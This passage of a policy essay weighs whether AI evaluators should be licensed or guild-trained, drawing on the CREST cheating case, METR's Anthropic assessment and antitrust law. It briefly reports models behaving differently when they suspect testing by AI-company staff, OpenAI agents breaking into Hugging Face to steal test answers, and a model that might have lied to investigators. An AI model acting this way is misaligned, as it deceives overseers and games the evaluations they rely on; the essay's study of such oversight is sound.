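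CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as the employer but found no sign that any candidate had gained an unfair advantage. Nobody established who had posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal*. CREST did not expel NCC Group, because the breaches fell short of the threshold for expulsion, but it imposed new security and process requirements on the firm.

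That may have been a fair result, since the investigator found no evidence that the firm had known about or approved of the breaches. The process was harder to trust. CREST's chair was a director at NCC Group. He took no part in the inquiry, but the panel that decided what to do was made up of representatives of other CREST members, who might go easy on a fellow member or be glad to punish a competitor. Outsiders also had less information than they wanted. In May 2021 CREST declined to publish the investigator's full report because it had promised witnesses confidentiality, as The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) recounts. It released a shorter report in August.

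Practical examinations are especially vulnerable to leaks, because good tasks take a long time to write and examiners want to reuse them. An examination for AI evaluators would have the same weakness, since a candidate who had memorised how to break one model's safeguards could pass without being able to test another model.

CREST's position in CHECK has changed. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) replaced the approved examinations with professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a royal charter. Team leaders needed the Council's "Principal" title or the higher "Chartered" one by 31 March 2025, and other team members needed its "Practitioner" title by 31 March 2026. The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications* explains that anyone who missed their deadline can't work in CHECK until they obtain a title.

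The change is limited. According to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*, the older certificates still cover most of the technical requirements for a title, so the new assessment mainly adds non-technical skills. The UK government describes the Council as the profession's self-regulatory body, so the trade still has a large part in deciding who is competent. But a body that sells examinations no longer decides alone whether passing them is enough. The last deadline was eight months ago, so it is too early to know whether the titles have improved testing.

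Security testing had years of established practice before these titles arrived, which seems to be the usual order. CDEI, a British government unit, interviewed experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of a field's governance to mature.

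### Can a professional body protect an honest auditor?

An auditor who refuses to sign a false report may lose the client to another who will sign it. If every auditor belonged to one body, and that body expelled anyone who signed a false report, the client would have no one else to sign it. This is the best argument for giving a guild power over auditors, and simple arithmetic shows when it would work.

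Suppose an honest report would cost an auditor a client worth £50,000, while expulsion would cost her £400,000 in future earnings. If she cares only about money, she will be honest when the chance of expulsion for a false report is more than one in eight. Limiting entry could help, because when auditors are scarce, one who loses a client can quickly replace it. If an honest report then costs her only £10,000, any chance above one in 40 is enough. Higher fees alone would help less, because they raise the value of the client as well as of membership. If nobody checks the reports, the chance of expulsion is zero, and neither limited entry nor higher fees will make her honest.

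Gujarat's old system was close to that last case. The regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate, but it thought the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed most of them only as a formality. Duflo and colleagues think the better pay under the new system may have helped by giving auditors more to lose, now that someone was checking their work. They also argue that the fee had to cover the cost of the work, whereas competition had pushed the old fee below it. A guild that set a minimum fee might have prevented this, but factories could still have chosen its most lenient member.

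Direct evidence of a professional body backing an auditor against a client is harder to find. Neither the Gujarat study nor the inquiry into NCC Group, which concerned cheating in examinations, describes such a case. CREST promises in its whistleblowing policy to protect people who raise concerns in good faith. That promise is worth having, but it isn't evidence that CREST would help a tester who had lost her biggest client by refusing to soften a report.

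The CHECK scheme's rules should give testers more practical help. If a customer insists on a test that the firm thinks is inappropriate, the firm must record its advice and the customer's decision in the report. The report must also list any customer restrictions that affected the testing. Every contract must allow the firm to give NCSC a copy of the report. *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* (Cradduck, 2025), a guide from a testing firm, tells testers to expect frequent and detailed reviews. A tester under pressure can therefore say that she has to record the problem and that the government may read the report.

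These rules would protect testers however they were trained, so they don't require an apprenticeship or admission by existing members. But someone must have the power to exclude firms that break them. In CHECK, a government agency has that power. It doesn't compete with the firms it approves, and it has its own reasons to want government systems tested properly.

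## Is AI evaluation settled enough to test people on?

CREST could examine penetration testers because their trade already had years of established practice. An exam for AI evaluators would need questions with agreed answers that stay correct until the certificate expires. Some parts of AI evaluation meet that standard, but many methods for finding dangerous abilities don't.

### What practitioners agree on

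Practitioners agree more about which subjects an evaluator should know than about how she should use them. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed between November 2024 and February 2025 wanted evaluators to have a solid grounding in statistics and data science. The legal skill they described was mainly turning a legal requirement into something an engineer can test. Risk management included knowing where advising a client ends and auditing it begins.

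An examiner could write questions on all of these, but the interviewees disagreed about how to apply them, partly because they did different jobs. People who audit older predictive systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, had fairly well-established ways to measure bias. Methods for testing generative AI had fallen behind the technology. One interviewee thought the practices for evaluating agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that rough guess is close to right, someone who had passed an examination in testing chatbots would have to learn most of the job again to evaluate agents.

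The interviewees agreed most on wanting common standards, but many worried that standards narrow the work. Their usual example was New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which requires auditors to calculate an "impact ratio", the share of one group's applicants that the software selects divided by the share for the group it selects most often. One interviewee objected that the law ignores accuracy. Software that chose applicants by lottery would score close to a perfect 1, although it would be useless for finding good employees. An examination based on the law would mostly test simple arithmetic.

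Some interviewees still thought the law was a useful start because it made audits a normal part of business. Others feared that even a short period under a poor standard would turn auditing into paperwork, and they seem to have been closer to the truth in this case. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology in September 2026, describes the law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. It also warns that badly designed assessment could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public.

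Interviewees also complained that the ISO/IEC 42001 standard often requires only that a process exist. One auditor said a company could meet some of its criteria with "the littlest amount" of effort or with an enormous amount. The auditor must then do the harder part of the job, judging how good the process is, without guidance from the standard.

Interviewees did not agree on who should write the standards or certify people, and several suggested their own organisations. Some also doubted that experienced evaluators would bother with a certificate. If only newcomers took the examination, passing it could become a sign of inexperience. Making the certificate a legal requirement would solve that problem but wouldn't improve the examination.

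### How far practice has common standards

The research literature is even less uniform than the interviews suggest. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews work on system integration audits, which check how the parts of an AI system work together and with the people who use it. Such an audit might examine how doctors use the recommendations of a hospital's diagnostic software. The researchers screened 4,259 documents, found 58 that met their criteria, and compared these with audits in aerospace, where independent auditors follow a recognised standard and test the whole system.

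Only 26 of the 58 documents use the word "auditor" for anyone involved, and most of those don't describe the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. Most of the audits have no independent outside auditor. Nearly three-quarters take an internal approach, possibly because outsiders can't get the data. Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents refer to an established standard or certification. The 58 documents contain more than 28 approaches to auditing and 33 qualities to assess, from accountability to the compatibility of software versions.

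These figures probably exaggerate the disorder among working auditors. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases, in November 2024, and about two-thirds of the documents propose a method instead of applying an existing one. Academics gain more from inventing a method than from repeating someone else's. But the review is still a bad sign for plans to examine auditors soon, because it shows little agreement on what an auditor's role is, let alone on which method to use.

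More recent sources describe much the same situation. In the September 2026 *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype method and sets out five requirements for such methods, including evidence that the method is usable and effective. An examiner would want that evidence before marking anyone down for using a different method.

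Even a good common standard would cover only part of the work. CDT (2025) distinguishes testing a system against a defined benchmark or requirement from a more open investigation of a particular harm. Testing gives regulators a clear reason to act, for instance by keeping a product off the market, while open investigation can reveal that the established tests are inadequate. An examination is much easier to write for testing than for open investigation, so a profession that relied on examinations might end up with too few people who could investigate.

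### What a 2025 syllabus would have got wrong

A syllabus written in 2025 would already be out of date on how to interpret test scores, examine a model's internals and tell whether it is behaving naturally.

Test scores can change quickly. When ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November ARC Prize verified a score of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. An evaluator taught in spring that this test showed what AI couldn't do would have been wrong by November. The same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, so almost 30 points depended on how the testers ran it. Learning to ask about the setup would have been useful to evaluators in 2025 and still is.

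Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. A 2025 course would probably have focused mostly on explaining a network's mechanisms piece by piece. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from seeking a complete explanation, which had proved difficult. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that translating a model's internal activity into text had become workable. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. An examiner setting an exam this month would have to choose between a method the team has made a lower priority and one it doesn't yet fully trust.

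Models can also change their answers according to who seems to be testing them, which is a new problem for evaluators. According to Krywko, researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, so a 2025 syllabus could sensibly have told evaluators to look there. Newer models no longer do this, and Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

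Experienced people disagree about what to do instead. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to observe models when the models don't detect that they're being watched. Steinhardt objects that human review of random samples of a model's use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points are reasonable, so an examiner couldn't fairly mark either wrong.

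Evaluators also have new kinds of work. In July 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR outlined how outsiders could investigate an AI agent that had acted against people's wishes. It has also investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A candidate who had studied only tests run before a model's release would have had little preparation for either task.

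Other lessons from early 2025 still hold. The interviewees in *Going pro?* knew that a generative model can answer the same question differently each time, and that a small change in wording can alter the result. They concluded that evaluators need to test many versions of a prompt. Groves and colleagues also suggest that certificates should expire, citing Britain's toxicologists, who renew theirs every five years. Five years may be fine for a certificate in statistics but would be far too long for one in current AI testing methods.

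### The case for learning on the job

If much of the skill changes too fast to write down, newcomers may learn it better by working alongside an evaluator. METR's study of Anthropic is a good example of what they could learn. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

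METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining scores from many tests, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anyone with good training in statistics could learn to calculate such an interval.

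The next steps are harder to teach from a book. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the same tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thought this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR settled on "around twice" but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It also guessed, with no formula to produce the figure, that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen only to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

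METR also had to decide how to report evidence that it couldn't publish. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. A table lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed.

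The best argument for an apprenticeship is that only people who worked on METR's report could see how METR weighed the hidden evidence, much of which it thought had several plausible interpretations. Anyone can still learn how to present an uncertain conclusion by reading the published report.

Small choices of wording also took judgement. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both descriptions are accurate, but Anthropic's would probably worry readers less. METR accepted Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe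 from its July models was low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This argument calls for caution. A weaver's apprentice could see whether his master's cloth sold, but a trainee evaluator may never learn whether her teacher's judgement was right. Experienced people have also misjudged the pace of AI R&D. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They changed their minds when they saw the evidence, and that skill is worth learning from them. But their earlier misjudgement is a reason to have trainees work under several evaluators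 who disagree, rather than make one group's opinion the test for entry.

Working inside a developer can also teach bad habits. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk, and go for drinks with the staff, find it harder to criticise them. A trainee who hopes for a job at the company has even more reason to hold back criticism.

### How evaluators learn now

AI evaluation has no standard training route. Groves and colleagues describe people who brought their methods from finance and cybersecurity. Companies and associations such as BABL AI, ForHumanity and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors run courses for auditors, and BABL AI and ForHumanity also certify people. Those who test frontier models more often learn through research. Fellowships such as MATS work like short apprenticeships outside any guild, placing newcomers with an established researcher for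 a few months. Others come from AI developers. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before she founded METR.

Nobody keeps a register of these trainees like the one London kept of its apprentices, so it's hard to know how many there are or how many applicants fail to get a place. There must be few places to learn the most sensitive work. METR's project at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. Even if METR had taken a trainee for every experienced evaluator, it could have trained only two or three people. There may be many more places to learn ordinary auditing, since Groves and colleagues cite an estimate of about 80 specialised AI assurance companies in Britain.

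AI is also taking over some of the work that a trainee would have done. Evaluators often use one model to mark another's answers, since a model can grade thousands. METR used most of its free access to Anthropic's models for data analysis. When Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, published his own calculations about Anthropic's progress, he noted that Claude had checked the maths but a second person hadn't. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It is about building AI, but evaluators also spend much of their time writing code and running experiments.

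These tools create a problem when an evaluator uses a developer's model to study that same developer. There is no sign that Claude distorted METR's results, but an evaluator would still want to check such work by other means, especially now that models adjust their behaviour to whoever is using them.

AI agents could make a long apprenticeship less useful and harder to pay for. In Wallis's account, London masters could afford to train boys because the boys were useful from the first week. If an agent can sort the data and write the test scripts cheaply, a trainee has little to offer until she has learned to judge results. Her employer would then have the problem Epstein described, of paying to train someone whom a competitor then hires. Donors or governments could cover the cost, as they could for any training with wide public benefits.

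Trainees may also learn faster with agents, because they can run several small evaluations in the time that one used to take. Someone who started a two-year apprenticeship in December 2024 would be finishing now, having spent much of her first year on tasks that an agent can do today. The number of evaluations she had completed, and what reviewers thought of them, would be better evidence of her skill than the length of her apprenticeship.

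### What an examination could cover

The more general parts of the job change slowly enough to test people on. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that auditors can use the existing framework for assurance engagements, which gives separate roles to the organisation responsible for a system, the party that commissions the audit, the auditor and the people who rely on the report. On this view, the field mainly lacks AI-specific content. BABL AI sells audits and training, so it has an interest in the answer, but the interviews and the scoping review also support this view.

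Basic research skills can already expose serious faults in a safety argument. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and its poorly framed, vague questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people answer such surveys. A candidate could learn to spot most of these faults in a general course on survey design.

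A question about safeguards could be just as general. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 attacks of one kind on a model and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent, she can be 95 per cent confident only that such attacks succeed less than about 6 per cent of the time, so somebody who tried 1,000 times might still succeed dozens of times. This calculation will still be right in ten years, whatever models look like then, although her choice of attacks may be out of date within months.

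The table divides the work in this way.

| Part of the job | Stable enough to examine | Better learned and updated in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Sample sizes, repeated runs, varied prompts | Which tests are still hard enough, and how to set up the latest agents |
| Safeguard tests | What a failed attack does and doesn't prove | Which attacks work now |
| Models that notice testing | Why behaviour in a test may differ from behaviour in use | How to detect the difference |
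| Interpretability | How to check a tool before relying on it | Which tools to use |
| Compliance audits | Sampling records, interviewing staff, comparing claims with logs | Current laws and company safety policies |
| Reports | Stating methods, uncertainty and limits on access | Describing secret evidence without revealing it |
| Independence | Recognising and disclosing conflicts of interest | Staying critical while working inside a company |

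An examination on the middle column would be worth having, and people from statistics, medicine or accounting could pass it without first working for an established evaluator. The examination would also fit the separate certificates for technical testing, risk management and law that Groves and colleagues recommend.

Such an examination would not test the skill that a developer or regulator most wants to buy, which is finding a danger that others have missed. Someone could pass it without ever having tested a model. The British government's view that a regulated professional body might be premature seems right for this part of the job, at least until examiners can measure the skill directly. They could, for example, hide known flaws in a model and count how many a candidate finds.

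## Who would run an evaluators' guild, and whom would it shut out?

Someone would have to write and mark an examination for evaluators and decide who may take it. The organisations best placed to do this call themselves institutes, associations and consortiums. They ask for standards, qualifications and certificates rather than a guild or union, but a body can control admission without being called either.

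*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described a race in September to become the outside evaluators that AI companies use. The White House preferred to let the industry police itself, and one official said the companies had the most expertise.

### Accountants and security assessors

Accountants start with an advantage, because California's AB 1405 already accepts their profession's rules on competence. In National Law Review's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, an accountant describes "a regulated profession grounded in trust". Accountants also want to help write the tests. A report by the American and Canadian institutes urged them to become "active players in developing the criteria and assurance requirements for AI", according to NYSSCPA, New York's society of certified public accountants. Their firms would gain a large new line of work.

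The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) also has a product, a joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that it announced in October 2026. AIUC sells certification, audits and insurance for AI agents. The partners call the joint certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

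The certification combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy, with certification against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, which includes technical tests of the agents every quarter. Only licensed accounting firms can issue SOC 2 reports. If customers came to insist on the combined certificate, a firm of safety researchers would need an accounting firm as a partner, however good the researchers' tests were.

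Accounting firms are also moving into the technical half. Schellman, which describes itself as a top 50 accounting firm, was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor. Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, announced its accreditation in November. KPMG has joined the consortium that helps shape the standard.

AIUC has a reason to test carefully, because it loses money if it insures an agent it wrongly certified. That is a better incentive than most certifiers have. It is weaker for catastrophes, where the loss could far exceed what the policy would pay.

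Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), argued in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord left "a critical gap" by not defining who may carry out its independent assessments. She called for "minimum qualifications for assessors", disclosure of conflicts of interest, transparent methods and independent checks on quality. The article discloses that her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably meet any such minimum and face fewer rivals.

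She is right that two developers could satisfy the accord with audits of very different rigour. Her proposals on disclosure and quality checks would help regardless of who did the audits. Her case for minimum qualifications is harder to judge because she doesn't specify them. She accepts that neither technical skill nor assurance experience automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system, which is a reason to set requirements for teams rather than individuals.

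The EU already uses accountancy methods to audit algorithms. Its Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and the European Commission based the audit rules on ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts. BABL AI, which had lobbied for that choice, reports that the largest accounting firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. The field struggled to assess how the algorithms actually behaved, because few criteria existed and each audit firm had to develop its own. This evidence suggests that accountants are well qualified to set rules on independence and reporting, but poorly qualified to decide who is fit to test a model.

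### Computing institutes and the auditors' own association

BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, welcomed the government's commitment to "the creation of an AI assurance profession". Its chief executive, Sharron Gunn, supported having a consortium that includes professional bodies recommend routes to registration and certification. BCS also describes professional bodies as essential to a high-quality market. BCS sells memberships, so it could gain from a new profession.

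An institute with members in many occupations has less reason than a specialist association to protect any one occupation. It also has less expertise in testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, so it would have to borrow examiners from the small group of people who know how to do it.

The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is closer to a guild, since it represents the auditors themselves. It is developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise training courses. Recognition would matter little while anyone can practise, but if a licensing law relied on the association's list of recognised courses, the association would gain the kind of power over training that Friedman described in American medicine.

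For now, several certifiers compete. BABL AI and ISACA each sell a certificate for AI auditors, and the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, offers a related one in AI governance. Newcomers rejected by one body can apply to another, though buyers may not know which certificate to trust. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has argued for a professional field that is "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies".

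### Non-profit evaluators

The non-profit groups that test frontier models have asked mostly for better conditions for doing their work. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It calls for at least open-ended access to query a model, enough computing power and time, and freedom to choose methods and present results. These demands fall on developers, and the standard does not require evaluators to serve an apprenticeship. After the Hugging Face incident, METR also asked AI companies to log misbehaviour by their agents and, according to The Decoder, to have independent researchers investigate the worst cases or at least review the findings.

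These groups would gain access and influence, but the requests are sound, because even an excellent evaluator can't find much in a model she can barely use. Giving the same groups control over admission would be riskier. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the leading companies. For example, an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

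METR responds that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Neither tie shows that anyone softened a finding, but in a field this small, members of an admissions panel would often know the candidates, their employers and the companies they test.

### What the developers want

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. In a letter quoted in a California State Assembly committee's analysis, they asked that auditors be "independent, standards-based and standards-bound professionals" who hold certificates proving their expertise, owe a duty of confidentiality, and face consequences for misconduct. They also called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent".

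Each point is reasonable, and a company does need to know that an auditor will protect its secrets. But together they would delay compulsory audits until an auditing profession existed, and it is hard to build one without audits to perform. The Chamber also opposed the version of SB 813 that proposed a state commission to write standards. It argued that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about every industry, and pointed to standards organisations that convene thousands of experts over many years. This is a fair criticism of the commission, but a process that takes many years would suit companies that don't want audits.

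Anthropic has gone further towards licensing. In June 2026 it proposed compulsory independent evaluation of the most advanced developers, and suggested that government consider "exploring a licensing system to qualify evaluators". Approval from a licensed evaluator would probably be worth more to Anthropic than approval from an unknown firm. But the proposal also included government or pooled funding, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on one developer, and money for new organisations that want to become evaluators. It would leave evaluators largely free to publish criticism. With these additions, a licence might bring more people into the trade than it kept out, but a legislature that adopted the licence without the funding would get the opposite result.

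Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Developers have the skill and the computers to do it. They would also have the same reasons to be lenient that accounting firms had when they reviewed each other before Enron.

### The people left outside

Some of the most useful audits came from people no institute had approved. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found that it rated Black defendants as riskier than white ones even after allowing for factors such as age and prior crimes. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, which Twitter later confirmed. Requiring a licence for all testing of AI systems would have made this work illegal, but requiring one only for audits that companies commission to prove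 compliance would not have affected it.

Small firms would have more trouble paying for credentials than qualifying for them. A large accounting firm can spread the cost of accreditation, insurance and quality reviews over hundreds of clients, while a new firm of four researchers may have only two clients. Desai raises a similar worry that small developers might be unable to afford the audits.

Evaluators outside rich countries already do much of the evaluation work without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 evaluation projects in or about Africa, and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint tests of AI models. It examines who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, money and model access it needed.

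Only two of the African projects reached what Adan and colleagues call high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda had a foundation grant, and a South African team called SAfriSenti used volunteers, rented cloud computers and its university's hardware. Projects that African researchers designed but ran on somebody else's infrastructure were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues admit that this is partly true by definition, since their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test.

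In the second joint test, Kenya's staff labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. By the third, they were designing new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the records still don't show them running any models. Canada's role was similar, so national wealth doesn't fully explain which countries ran models.

Leaving such people out can make evaluations worse. In the third test, automatic scoring of models' answers was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan evaluators were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring. An earlier test had found models giving partial instructions for harmful acts in Kiswahili alongside a disclaimer. An English-speaking evaluator would probably have missed the problem in these answers.

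A formal rule could add to this exclusion without mentioning nationality. None of the eight projects with an African evaluator documented all the minimum conditions in AEF-1, and Adan and colleagues think few academic evaluations anywhere would. If a regulator made those conditions an entry requirement, it would exclude people because developers had refused them access. The EU has an explicit nationality rule for the AI Act's scientific panel, where at least 80 per cent of the 60 independent experts must come from the EU or a few associated countries, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

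### The barriers that exist already

Outsiders already face serious obstacles, even though no licence is required. Developers decide who gets access to their models. Researchers who probe a public model without permission risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Computing can cost far more than any likely examination fee.

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident involved all of these except the legal threats. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was running internally had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The investigators had to understand the behaviour of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The work took six days instead of the planned two. They used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the reading, which took about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied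 free.

A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The Next Web points out that one company was the subject of the inquiry, its funder and the maker of its main tool. Two experts quoted in Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

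An academic with better ideas about the attack couldn't have started a rival inquiry, because she would have needed OpenAI's records and either $400,000 or OpenAI's generosity. A certificate wouldn't have given her any of these, so abolishing every formal entry rule would do little to open this part of the trade to newcomers. A licence could even let more people in, if the law gave holders a right to see the records, protection from legal threats and money from a common fund. Without any of these, a licence would be one more obstacle, and developers would still choose among the licence holders.

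### How fast a guild could grow

Suppose a guild recognises 300 qualified evaluators, allows one apprentice for every three of them and sets a three-year apprenticeship. About 33 of its 100 apprentices qualify each year if their start dates are spread evenly and all of them finish. The number of evaluators would grow by 11 per cent in the first year if none left. If a tenth leave each year, perhaps for better-paid work at AI developers, 30 of the 33 new evaluators only replace those who left.

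| Apprentices to qualified evaluators | Term | Newly qualified in the first year | Growth if nobody leaves | Growth if 10% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 3 years | 100 | 33% | 23% |
| 1 to 3 | 1 year | 100 | 33% | 23% |
| 1 to 3 | 2 years | 50 | 17% | 7% |
| 1 to 3 | 3 years | 33 | 11% | 1% |
| 1 to 5 | 3 years | 20 | 7% | −3% |
| 1 to 5 | 5 years | 12 | 4% | −6% |

Cutting the apprenticeship from three years to one increases the supply of evaluators as much as tripling the number of apprentices, without giving each evaluator more people to teach.

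Whether 11 per cent is enough depends on which audits the law reserves for members. Illinois will require each of the largest developers to have one audit a year. If there are ten such developers, and each audit takes 28 person-weeks, like METR's study of Anthropic, about six people working 46 weeks a year could do them all. Two audits a year, as in the federal draft, would require about 12 people, or about 120 if each audit took ten times as long. The guild's 300 members could manage that, although conflicts of interest would rule some of them out. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that technical talent isn't what independent verification lacks, and these estimates support that claim for this small group of developers.

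The answer changes if the guild also controls ordinary compliance audits. California legislators considered bills this year that would require yearly audits of companion chatbots, and other laws may follow. If companies needed 5,000 audits a year at eight person-weeks each, the trade would need about 870 people. If every three evaluators trained one apprentice, the guild would grow by a third each term, from 300 members to 400, 533, 711 and 948. If nobody left, it would reach 870 in about 11 years with three-year terms, or in less than four years with one-year terms. Until then, members could charge more, and some companies would wait for an auditor or hire one who rushed the work.

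BCS cites an estimate that about 12,500 people worked in AI assurance in Britain alone in 2024. Most of them probably couldn't test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, but many could check whether a chatbot company had kept its records. A guild that admitted only frontier evaluators and reserved both kinds of work for its members would create a shortage by shutting out people who could do the record checks.

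### What American antitrust law allows

Rival firms in the United States can't simply agree to keep others out of their trade. In the 1930s members of the Fashion Originators' Guild of America refused to supply shops that sold copies of their dresses. The guild argued that it was stopping piracy, but in 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order against the boycott. Firms in an evaluators' guild would risk a similar order if they refused to work for any developer that also hired non-members.

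States have more freedom to restrict competition. Since *Parker v. Brown* in 1943, federal antitrust law hasn't applied to a state's own decision to do so. North Carolina's dental board claimed this immunity for the warning letters it sent in a campaign against cheap teeth whitening. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2015, by six votes to three, because practising dentists controlled the board and the state didn't actively supervise it. The state's dentistry law didn't mention whitening, and no official outside the board had reviewed the letters.

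A board that loses immunity hasn't necessarily broken the law, because its opponents must still prove that it restrained competition unreasonably. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the board should have been immune simply because it was a state agency. He also expected courts to have trouble deciding how many practitioners it takes to control a board and who counts as active in the market. AI evaluators would raise similar difficulties. METR, for example, takes no payment from frontier developers, so a court might have to decide whether its staff compete with the commercial firms whose applications they would judge.

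The decision restricts boards more than legislatures. Dentists could have kept the teeth-whitening business if North Carolina's legislature had clearly reserved it for them, and antitrust law generally protects people who lobby for such a statute. Evaluators who wanted to close their trade to outsiders could still do so lawfully by persuading a state to pass the restriction as law.

A private association has no such immunity. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court treated a minimum fee schedule for lawyers as price-fixing. Three years later it struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, and refused to consider the society's argument that low bids would lead to dangerous work. If an evaluators' guild set a minimum fee and argued that cheap audits are unsafe, a court would refuse to consider that argument too, even though low fees probably did make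 audits worse in Gujarat. A state could lawfully set the fee, or pay it from a common fund.

Employees can organise more freely than firms, because labour law exempts most ordinary union activity from antitrust. The staff of a testing organisation could form a union and bargain over pay, workloads or protection for people who refuse to change a finding. They still couldn't legally insist on a closed shop, and independent evaluation firms couldn't get the exemption by calling their association a union.

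## Which admission rules keep the training without the monopoly?

A legislature can keep some of a guild's rules and drop the rest. It can also test evaluators by giving them a system with a known flaw and seeing whether they find it.

### Certificates and track records

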